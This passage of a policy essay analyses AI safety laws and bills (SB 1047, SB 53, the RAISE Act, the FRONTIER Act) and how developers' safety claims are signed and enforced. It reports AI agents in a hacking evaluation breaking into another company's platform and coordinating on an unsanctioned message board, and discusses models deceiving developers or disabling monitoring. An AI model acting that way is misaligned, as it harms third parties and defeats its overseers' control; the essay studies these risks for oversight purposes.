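This evidence doesn't quite settle whether Waymo's cars would meet the British standard, because it compares them with an average driver. The careful and competent driver in the standard would have fewer crashes, though probably more than a twentieth of the average. The Department for Transport also cautions that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies.

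Most of the evidence on serious crashes arrives after the manufacturer has certified the vehicle. In California, a manufacturer can apply for a permit after 50,000 test miles. At the benchmark rate, a human driver would have about a 1% chance of a serious crash over that distance, and even a car ten times as dangerous would usually complete it without one. So when the manufacturer certifies that it is satisfied the vehicle is safe, it is relying mostly on simulations, minor incidents and engineering arguments. The DMV can suspend the permit later if the crash rate proves too high.

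### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

A developer of a general-purpose AI model would have trouble producing figures like Waymo's, even long after release. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of how often a car could have crashed. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is perhaps the number of conversations, but ten million requests for recipes provide no evidence of how the model would respond to someone who wanted to make a nerve agent. City streets vary too, but Waymo had crash records for each area and used them to adjust for the differences.

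Harm from a model is also harder to count than harm from a vehicle. A crash leaves damaged vehicles and often a police report, and federal rules require the company to report it. If someone used a model to help plan a poisoning, the developer might never find out. Investigators who did find the conversation would still have to determine how much the model had contributed.

Catastrophic misuse also lacks a human benchmark. A driverless taxi does the same job as a human driver on the same roads, so their crashes can be compared. For misuse, the relevant comparison is between what a malicious person could do with and without the model. Researchers can test parts of that question experimentally, but police records don't contain the answer. A regulator can also learn about driverless cars from a few hundred minor crashes before anyone dies, but nobody would want to wait for a series of disasters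 that each killed more than 50 people to learn about misuse.

Both California and Britain make the problem easier by approving a car for particular places and conditions. A car that is safe on dry streets in Phoenix may be dangerous on an icy road in Scotland, but nobody has to certify that it is safe everywhere. Developers could do something similar for an AI product with one narrow job. If a company sold a model only to hospitals for reading mammograms, it could count the tumours the model missed and compare that with how many radiologists miss. But narrow approval wouldn't help much with a model that millions of people can ask about anything.

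## Two AI bills that asked for a claim of safety: SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

California also tried to require a claim of safety from AI developers, but without crash statistics or driving examiners to help check it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was amended ten times between March and August 2024. Over that period, the requirement changed from a sworn certificate about what a model could do to an unsworn statement that the company had complied with the bill. The governor still vetoed the bill. A year later, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but legislators removed the ban before the law took effect.

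### A sworn claim about an untrained model

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It required developers to decide, before training such a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

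A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through crimes the model committed by itself. Other threats of similar severity counted too. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The developer also had to account for modifications made after training, so it couldn't rely on safeguards that an expert might remove.

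A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties, but it had to explain its grounds to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, in a certificate signed "under penalty of perjury". A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. It then had to test the finished model. If the results supported a positive determination, it certified its compliance and supplied the basis for the determination, with its test methods and results. Otherwise the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a certificate of compliance every year.

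Only the certificate before training was under penalty of perjury, which is odd because that was when the developer knew least about the model. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a clearly harmless one, but the developer would still have had to predict the scores.

The positive safety determination was a substantive safety claim, and in one respect it was more demanding than specimen B. The developer had to exclude a dangerous capability itself, whereas someone who signs specimen B can admit that the model has one and argue that the safeguards make the remaining risk reasonable. However, "can reasonably exclude" describes what the evidence supports, so discovering a dangerous capability after release wouldn't have shown that the developer was wrong to make the claim.

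The bill had a fairly good way to challenge the claim without waiting for the model to do something unexpected. A determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. Either counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain official and expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release. If a rival had published a method for getting dangerous chemistry advice out of similar models and the developer never tried it, the regulator could have pointed to the publication and the missing test. But the only stated consequence was that the developer lost the benefit of its determination, and the bill didn't make an unreasonable determination perjury.

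### The swearing spreads

By 16 April, the California Legislature had replaced the positive safety determination with the more modestly named "limited duty exemption". The operative wording still required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. But the first draft's "shall" had become "may", so the developer no longer had to decide whether its model qualified.

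The draft made the penalties stricter, however, by requiring all three certificates (before training, after testing and annually) to be made under penalty of perjury. It also added a good-faith exception for developers that wrongly claimed the exemption before training. A developer would still count as complying with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

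On 5 June the California Legislature softened the claim but kept the three sworn certificates. The amended bill required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This made the claim easier to sign honestly but no easier to prove false, because the bill didn't specify how much certainty was enough.

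The exemption lasted about two more weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, objected that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop developers from training frontier models altogether. The Chamber was exaggerating, because the exemption was optional by then and a developer without one could still train its model if it took the listed precautions. But the committee's other reason for abolishing the exemption was that it made little sense to call all very large models risky and then let their developers excuse some of them.

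Since February, the annual certificate had included an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent harm. The committee's amendments also required the signer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the testing that supported the certificate, and contact information for any outsiders they had relied on.

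Both additions are useful. An officer who has to assess residual risk can admit that it exists, and an investigator can compare the assessment with what the safety team wrote privately. The description of the signer's checks would help show what the signer knew, which prosecutors failed to prove in Richard Scrushy's trial, and an officer who listed almost no checks would look careless.

### From certificate to statement

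The August amendments removed the threat of perjury. The final text passed by the California Legislature replaced the annual certificate with a "statement of compliance", which the chief technology officer or a more senior officer would sign and send to the Attorney General. The company would also have to send one within 30 days of first releasing a model. The final text kept the parts about residual risk and verification.

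| Version | Claim about the model | Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | After a determination based on testing; otherwise annual | Only the certificate before training |
| 16 April | Same words, renamed "limited duty exemption" | After testing; annual without an exemption | All three certificates |
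| 5 June | "Provide reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability | After testing; annual without an exemption | All three certificates |
| Committee amendments, June | No separate claim; flat ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | After release and annual | Both certificates |
| Final text, August | No separate claim; ban remains | After release and annual | Neither |

The same amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". In the June version, the company's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, the bill's term for disasters of the kind listed in the first draft. In the August version, the protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy the company's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. This shifted the standard from how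 the model would turn out to what the company did, which a court can examine much more easily. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks.

In the final statement, the officer had to state compliance with the whole of section 22603. Subdivision (c) of that section banned the release of a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, with no exception for a company that had taken reasonable care. An officer who signed was therefore vouching for the model as well as the process, because the statement included the claim that the model posed no unreasonable risk, which is specimen B by cross-reference. A supportive *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* offered little guidance,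 since it defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

The process requirements were better drafted. The protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The company would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests and, from 2026, get an independent audit every year. After checking the records, an officer could have signed a statement limited to those duties, and an investigator could have checked the same records later.

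It's less clear what would have happened to an officer who lied. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the amended bill imposed only civil penalties for false statements to authorities. The final text was weaker. Apart from a separate fine for retaliating against whistleblowers, the Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false statement on its own would rarely meet that test. A court could still have ordered the company to correct it, and other state laws might have applied.

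When a fine was available, it could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, paid by the company. The bill set no penalty for the officer who signed, so the final statement wasn't really a certification. Auditors had less protection, because the bill allowed fines against an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something material, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

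The Senate passed the final version 29–9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, so the veto is little evidence about whether the signed statement would have been acceptable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts that Newsom then convened experts to work out another approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, called mainly for statements about process.

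### Could a wrong prediction have meant prison?

In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator published a letter opposing SB 1047, warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how somebody would misuse their product. Wiener and his supporters replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that opponents had misrepresented the bill.

The supporters were right about the main point. Reichel Law, a Sacramento law firm, explains that perjury requires proof that the speaker deliberately stated something they knew to be false. A developer who honestly concluded that a model was harmless, and then learned otherwise, would not have committed perjury. The bill's wording gave further protection because the certificate before training had to specify the basis for the developer's conclusion, so the sworn content was largely the developer's reasons. If the reasons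 were that the model had fewer parameters than an older one and would be trained on similar data, a prosecutor would have had to show that the developer had lied about one of those facts.

The good-faith exception covered only errors about the exemption that a company made before training, and only if the company reported them within 30 days of finishing training. It would not have protected a company that discovered its mistake a year after release. But the exception concerned compliance with the bill, and an honest mistake wouldn't have been perjury even without it.

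The supporters' reply left out a complication in California law. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. If a chief technology officer had no idea whether a model was dangerous but swore without qualification that it wasn't, a prosecutor could argue that this was perjury, even if the officer had no evidence of danger. The offence would be claiming knowledge the officer didn't have, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong still wouldn't be perjury. "Reasonable assurance" would also have helped the defence, because it was a qualified claim.

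The annual certificate was riskier to sign. From April the bill put it under penalty of perjury, and it covered compliance with the whole section, including the rule about unreasonable risk. That rule at first required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed such a risk, which the Assembly committee thought might mean only that they should try not to. In June the committee changed the rule to a flat prohibition but kept the penalty of perjury. The bill was therefore probably at its most demanding that summer, when an officer would have had to swear, indirectly, that there was no unreasonable risk. The certificate also lacked the phrase "based on my knowledge", which protects an unsure signer in the accuracy clauses of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate.

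The critics were wrong about bad predictions, but the certificate could have been hard for a conscientious officer to sign. An officer who thought the risk was probably reasonable, but couldn't rule out the alternative, would have had to decide whether "probably" was enough to swear to. A less reflective officer might not have noticed the problem. A prosecutor would most likely have charged only someone who faked test results or signed while privately calling the model too dangerous, because a jury would understand those cases.

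Removing perjury altogether gave up those cases too. Legislators could have kept a personal penalty for lies about facts and excluded predictions from it. The California Legislature's *AB 1993* (2010), a bill about written reports to legislators, took this approach. Its signed declaration that a report's factual contents were true did not apply to "any forecasts, predictions, recommendations, or opinions", and anyone who knowingly declared a material falsehood faced a civil penalty of up to $20,000. A similar clause in SB 1047 would have made an officer answerable for "we ran this test and the model failed" but not for "we expect no critical harm". This would have addressed Y Combinator's objection, and even a modest fine would have given the signer more reason to check the facts than the final bill did.

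### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it didn't require an executive to swear to anything. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting largely on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

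Every release under this rule would have implied specimen B, since a company that released a model was acting as if the risk was reasonable. But nobody would have signed that claim, so a court would not have had to examine a signer's honesty. The Attorney General would have needed to prove that the risk was unreasonable, but not that anyone at the company knew it. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and unlike SB 1047's main fines, these didn't require that anyone had been harmed. The bill separately forbade companies to knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required. This would have covered true but misleading statements, which a ban on false statements alone might miss after *Thompson*.

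The sponsors presented the bill as a way to hold companies to promises they had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had committed not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A company under commercial pressure might break such a promise, and the ban would have given the state a way to respond. Opponents in the technology industry argued that state rules would burden American companies while foreign competitors caught up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes answered that he had written the bill to exclude smaller companies.

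Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, a common arrangement in New York. The legislature passed the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in early 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the ban on unreasonable risk with a requirement, similar to California's, that large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The maximum fines fall to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

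Hochul's stated reason was consistency. She presented the law as building on California's approach to create a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. This is reasonable, since a company can comply with two similar laws more cheaply than with two different ones. But it doesn't show that the ban was a bad rule, because the laws would also have been consistent if California had adopted the ban.

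The amended law also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which already lets companies choose between certifying compliance with its cybersecurity rule and acknowledging that they fell short. The department would therefore have relevant experience to draw on if New York later decided that AI executives should sign a statement.

### What legislators gave up and what they gained

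Without the ban, New York has fewer legal grounds to act against a company that follows a bad framework. In the earlier example, a company's framework requires only a chemistry quiz. Under the June 2025 text, the Attorney General could have sued the company for releasing a dangerous model even though it had given the quiz and published the score. Under the amended law, the Attorney General would have to argue that the framework failed to meet the law's requirements, or rely on another law, such as ordinary negligence law.

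The ban might also have been useful even if no case reached court. A safety researcher who thought a model was too dangerous could have told the company's lawyers that releasing it would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than calling the release unwise. SB 1047 had gone further by protecting employees who told the state about an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law.

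The Attorney General would probably have won few cases under the ban. If a developer's experts thought the risk was acceptable and outside experts disagreed, a judge would have had to choose between them with no agreed standard. The strongest cases would have resembled the SEC's case against Boeing, in which Boeing's own files contradicted it. An example would be a case against a company that released a model after its safety team had formally concluded that the safeguards didn't work.

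A duty to follow a published framework is easier to enforce, because the Attorney General can use a company's records to prove that the company skipped a test. New York's version is also stronger than SB 1047's final text, which would usually have required harm or an imminent threat before a court could fine a company for skipping a test. But $1 million is trivial for the largest developers, so the publicity may deter them more than the fine.

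The case against the ban was strongest for models whose danger was in dispute, and much weaker for a model that had failed its developer's own tests. Legislators could have kept a narrower ban on releasing any model whose test results exceeded a limit in the developer's published framework. A court could have enforced that ban by comparing the results with the framework. Developers would have had a reason to set loose limits, but because the limits would have been public, outside experts could have criticised them before the next model came out.

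## Statements about process in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which mostly requires AI developers to describe what they do. The law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and report the results of their risk assessments. It doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model or require executives to sign anything. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes a similar approach but adds signatures from outside auditors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

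### What developers must publish in California

SB 53's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the previous year. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the central section, which says the company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and what it does about models that get around oversight inside the company.

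The company must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, their results, how far outsiders were involved, and any other steps the company took to follow the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

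These duties cover most of specimen A. The company must comply with its framework, so skipping a required test breaks the law even if nobody lies about it. A signed attestation would also name a person who had to check and provide evidence of what that person knew.

SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from adopting a worthless framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The company whose framework requires only a chemistry quiz would have to write something about all ten subjects, but it could write that it rarely uses outside assessors. It could also weaken the framework later. The law gives companies 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so the company could arguably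 drop a test, release a model the next day and justify the change four weeks later.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The rule covers both specimens. The law does not require a company to claim that its model is safe, but a company can be fined for making that claim without good grounds.

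The rule also covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires. It would cover a press release like Boeing's from an AI company, even one that sold no securities. It might also cover an interview, though a court would have to decide when an executive speaks for the company. The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was narrower on this point, since it dealt with knowing falsehoods in or about the required documents.

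In the power-grid example, researchers ran a test that the framework didn't mention and found a dangerous capability. The company could leave that test out of its transparency report without breaking the reporting rule, because the report has to summarise only the assessments made under the framework. But if the report concluded that the model showed no sign of dangerous capabilities, the omission would make the report misleading, and *Thompson* wouldn't prevent the Attorney General from suing.

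A good-faith exception protects a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive who has never opened the safety team's report announces that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, when the report found that it can. The executive may be sincere, but it's hard to call the statement reasonable when the company's own report contradicts it. Nobody would need to prove that the executive had read the report, which is the kind of proof that was missing at Richard Scrushy's trial.

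Legislators added the exception late, and the Assembly committee lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

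The exception seems reasonable to me because without it, a researcher who copied the wrong score into a report could have put the company in breach, even if everyone had been careful. The lower penalty is harder to defend. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it's far less. The penalty is civil and falls on the company, so an executive who knowingly approves a false statement risks nothing personally under SB 53.

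### Staying quiet about risk

One objection to the rule is that it gives companies a reason to say less about safety. The Attorney General can challenge a company's published estimate that its model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but has no such statement to challenge if a company never makes an estimate. A cautious lawyer would tell both companies to publish the required summaries in the driest possible language and leave out anything that resembles a conclusion about safety.

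The objection is partly right. The law limits what a company can leave out about the assessments its framework requires, because the company must summarise them and their results. But the company writes the framework, so it decides which assessments those are. If the framework doesn't call for an overall estimate of risk, the company needn't make one. The law encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but gives them no legal benefit for doing so.

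The good-faith exception makes candour less risky. A company that sets out its evidence, gives an honest estimate and explains its uncertainty should be safe even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. A company that states a low number while its own researchers believe a higher one has the most to fear, and the public loses little if that company keeps quiet. Still, lawyers tend to advise against avoidable risks, even small ones. The more reliable remedy is to require companies to answer a question, as federal regulators did with Cruise through the crash form. California could add a question about dangerous capabilities to the transparency report.

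### A break-in that may not have counted

SB 53 does require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, the law defines these incidents so narrowly that it arguably left out a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

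The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

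The break-in looks like a loss of control, but the law counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills somebody. The break-in also fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents deceived OpenAI by communicating on a message board it hadn't sanctioned. The definition excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception, but this was a test of hacking. OpenAI could still answer that the agents attacked another company and that coordinating in secret isn't the same as deceiving the developer. It could also dispute that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a judgement much like the one in specimen B.

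The quarterly summaries wouldn't fill the gap. They cover the company's assessments of risk from internal use, so a summary might mention a break-in if the company had assessed how the break-in affected that risk. But the summaries are confidential and may arrive months later.

This gap was deliberate. The committee lists a late amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies probably shouldn't have to report every minor malfunction, but reports of near misses are often the most useful, because they show what could go wrong while there is still time to prevent it. The gap would also weaken a process attestation, because an executive could truthfully certify that the company had reported every incident the law required, even if it had not reported an attack by its own models.

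The federal bill would come closer to covering the break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "loss of control" of a model in its list of incidents without requiring an injury, and gives the developer 72 hours to report. But it doesn't define the phrase, so a company that had shut its agents down within a few hours might say it had never lost control of them.

### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

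Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Much of the July text resembles SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a framework, comply with it and issue a transparency report with each new model. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Well-chosen requirements would rule out a framework with only a single chemistry quiz.

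The bill would also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a government-licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough.

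| Document | Who signs | What the signature covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit | Lead auditor | The audit's results, including whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework | Process |
| Verifier's assessment report | Verifier's lead partner or equivalent | The report is accurate and omits nothing material; the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules | Mostly process, but the report contains a judgement about risk |
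| Opinion on the developer's response | Verifier's lead partner or equivalent | Whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate | Substance, as a professional opinion |
| Transparency report | Nobody | – | – |
| Post-assessment report to the government | Nobody | – | – |

"Substantially complied" leaves room to dispute how many lapses are too many, as SolarWinds and the SEC did. But the auditor would also have to describe and explain every material deviation, so readers could judge for themselves. The bill protects the auditor's independence fairly well. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

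The July text would not require any executive at the developer to certify anything. Its closest provision is a registration form on which the company names three contacts, the first of whom receives inquiries. The auditor must also assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework, which should make it easier to identify the responsible person.

An outside auditor has less to gain from releasing the model than an executive does, and can sign on the basis of records without having to judge colleagues' work. But an auditor knows only what the company reveals. Although the bill gives auditors and verifiers access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need, they still have to know what to ask for. Executives who sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate have to vouch for what they told the auditor, and a similar clause would fit easily into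 the FRONTIER Act. The chief executive could certify that the company had given the verifier every result that bore on catastrophic risk, without certifying that the risk was acceptable.

### When risk is "acceptable"

The verifier assesses whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This standard is more definite than SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" because it specifies what to compare.

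On the simplest reading, the verifier multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and sees a 5% chance that it will cause $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. A colleague who put the chance at 20% would calculate $400 billion and fail it. Both might have read the same test results, and a year without a disaster wouldn't show which was right.

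The definition also allows risks that most people would find unacceptable, such as a 5% chance of a $2 trillion disaster, if the model is useful enough. If a $1 billion safeguard would reduce that chance to 1%, the definition doesn't clearly require the company to add it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A test of reasonableness would normally take such a cheap precaution into account. The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against profits, or how to account for cases where the people who benefit aren't the people in danger. The government could settle some of these questions in its rules for verifiers, but the formula is likely to permit more risk as models become more capable.

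A bad assessment wouldn't stop a release by itself. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. The company must then report the opinion to the government and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment. The July text doesn't directly require the company to make the corrections, although the regulations could. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

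The verifier must also submit a new report within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. A deadline like this would have made MORSECORP's delay in correcting its security score a violation in itself.

### Penalties in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements is narrower than California's. It applies only to transparency reports, not press releases, and forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in them. It also has a good-faith exception much like SB 53's, which is odd because someone who knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely be making it in good faith. The chief executive who never opened the nerve-agent report would probably be safe under the federal bill but could put the company in breach of SB 53.

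The bill is stricter about the report that a very large developer sends to the government after an assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report brings a penalty even if the developer did not know about it. A careful developer can meet this standard because the report mainly summarises what the verifier found. The government already has the verifier's own version, so an official can check the report in an afternoon.

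The maximum penalty in both cases is $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts separately. If a court treated a false transparency report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, the penalty for 100 days could reach $100 million. A developer could argue that it made the statement only once.

Verifiers face lighter penalties under the bill. The July text bars them from knowingly misrepresenting anything material but sets no fine for doing so. The main sanction is losing their licence, which the government must also revoke if models they verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This gives verifiers a good reason to write down their concerns, and perhaps too many of them. The bill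 also makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

General criminal law could still apply to individuals. Verifiers and very large developers would send reports to a federal department, so a deliberate lie in one would probably come under section 1001. Prosecutors would find it easier to build a case against the verifier's lead partner, who signs the report, than against an executive at the developer, whose role they would have to reconstruct from emails. The only prison term in the bill itself, up to 10 years, is for wilfully violating an emergency order or directing someone else to do so.

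Evidence of a deliberate lie often comes from insiders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents, but a faked test log wouldn't count as one. SB 53 does better by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and by requiring large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. But legislators removed contractors from the protection, which could exclude some of the outside testers who know most about a model.

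The advocacy group also objected that the bill would override state safeguards. The July text would stop states from enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that an earlier draft could displace three such state laws. That draft limited its main restriction on states to three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the July text sets no end date. The July text might also prevent a state from making chief executives certify that their companies comply with their frameworks, because such a certificate discloses information about a company's procedures.

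### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI executives signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

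The accord is a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies will adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

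This resembles the structure of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but without the executives' certificate. The executives signed a promise about what their companies would do, not a statement that anyone had done it. A company that never hired an auditor would have broken the promise, but that wouldn't show that its executive had lied in September. A prosecutor would have to prove that the executive never meant to keep the promise, and the accord carries no penalty in any case. Words like "robust" also leave each company to decide how much is enough.

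Even so, executives who signed the accord may find it harder to oppose a certification requirement. The accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A law could require each signatory to state once a year whether the company had hired the auditor, whether the board committee had met, and which of the auditor's findings remained unresolved. Executives who have publicly promised to take these steps would find it awkward to argue that they can't say whether they took them.

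## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over what a framework required

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks, by skipping safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require those safeguards for this model. The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about one line in a table. This is a problem for specimen A, whose main attraction is that an outsider could check it against the company's records.

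### One line in a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into categories, such as cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table sets out each threshold, the risk that comes with it and the safeguards for that risk. One of the safeguards for High cybersecurity reads:

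> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment"

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use inside OpenAI. The worry is that a model with hacking skills might escape its restrictions or disable the systems that monitor it.

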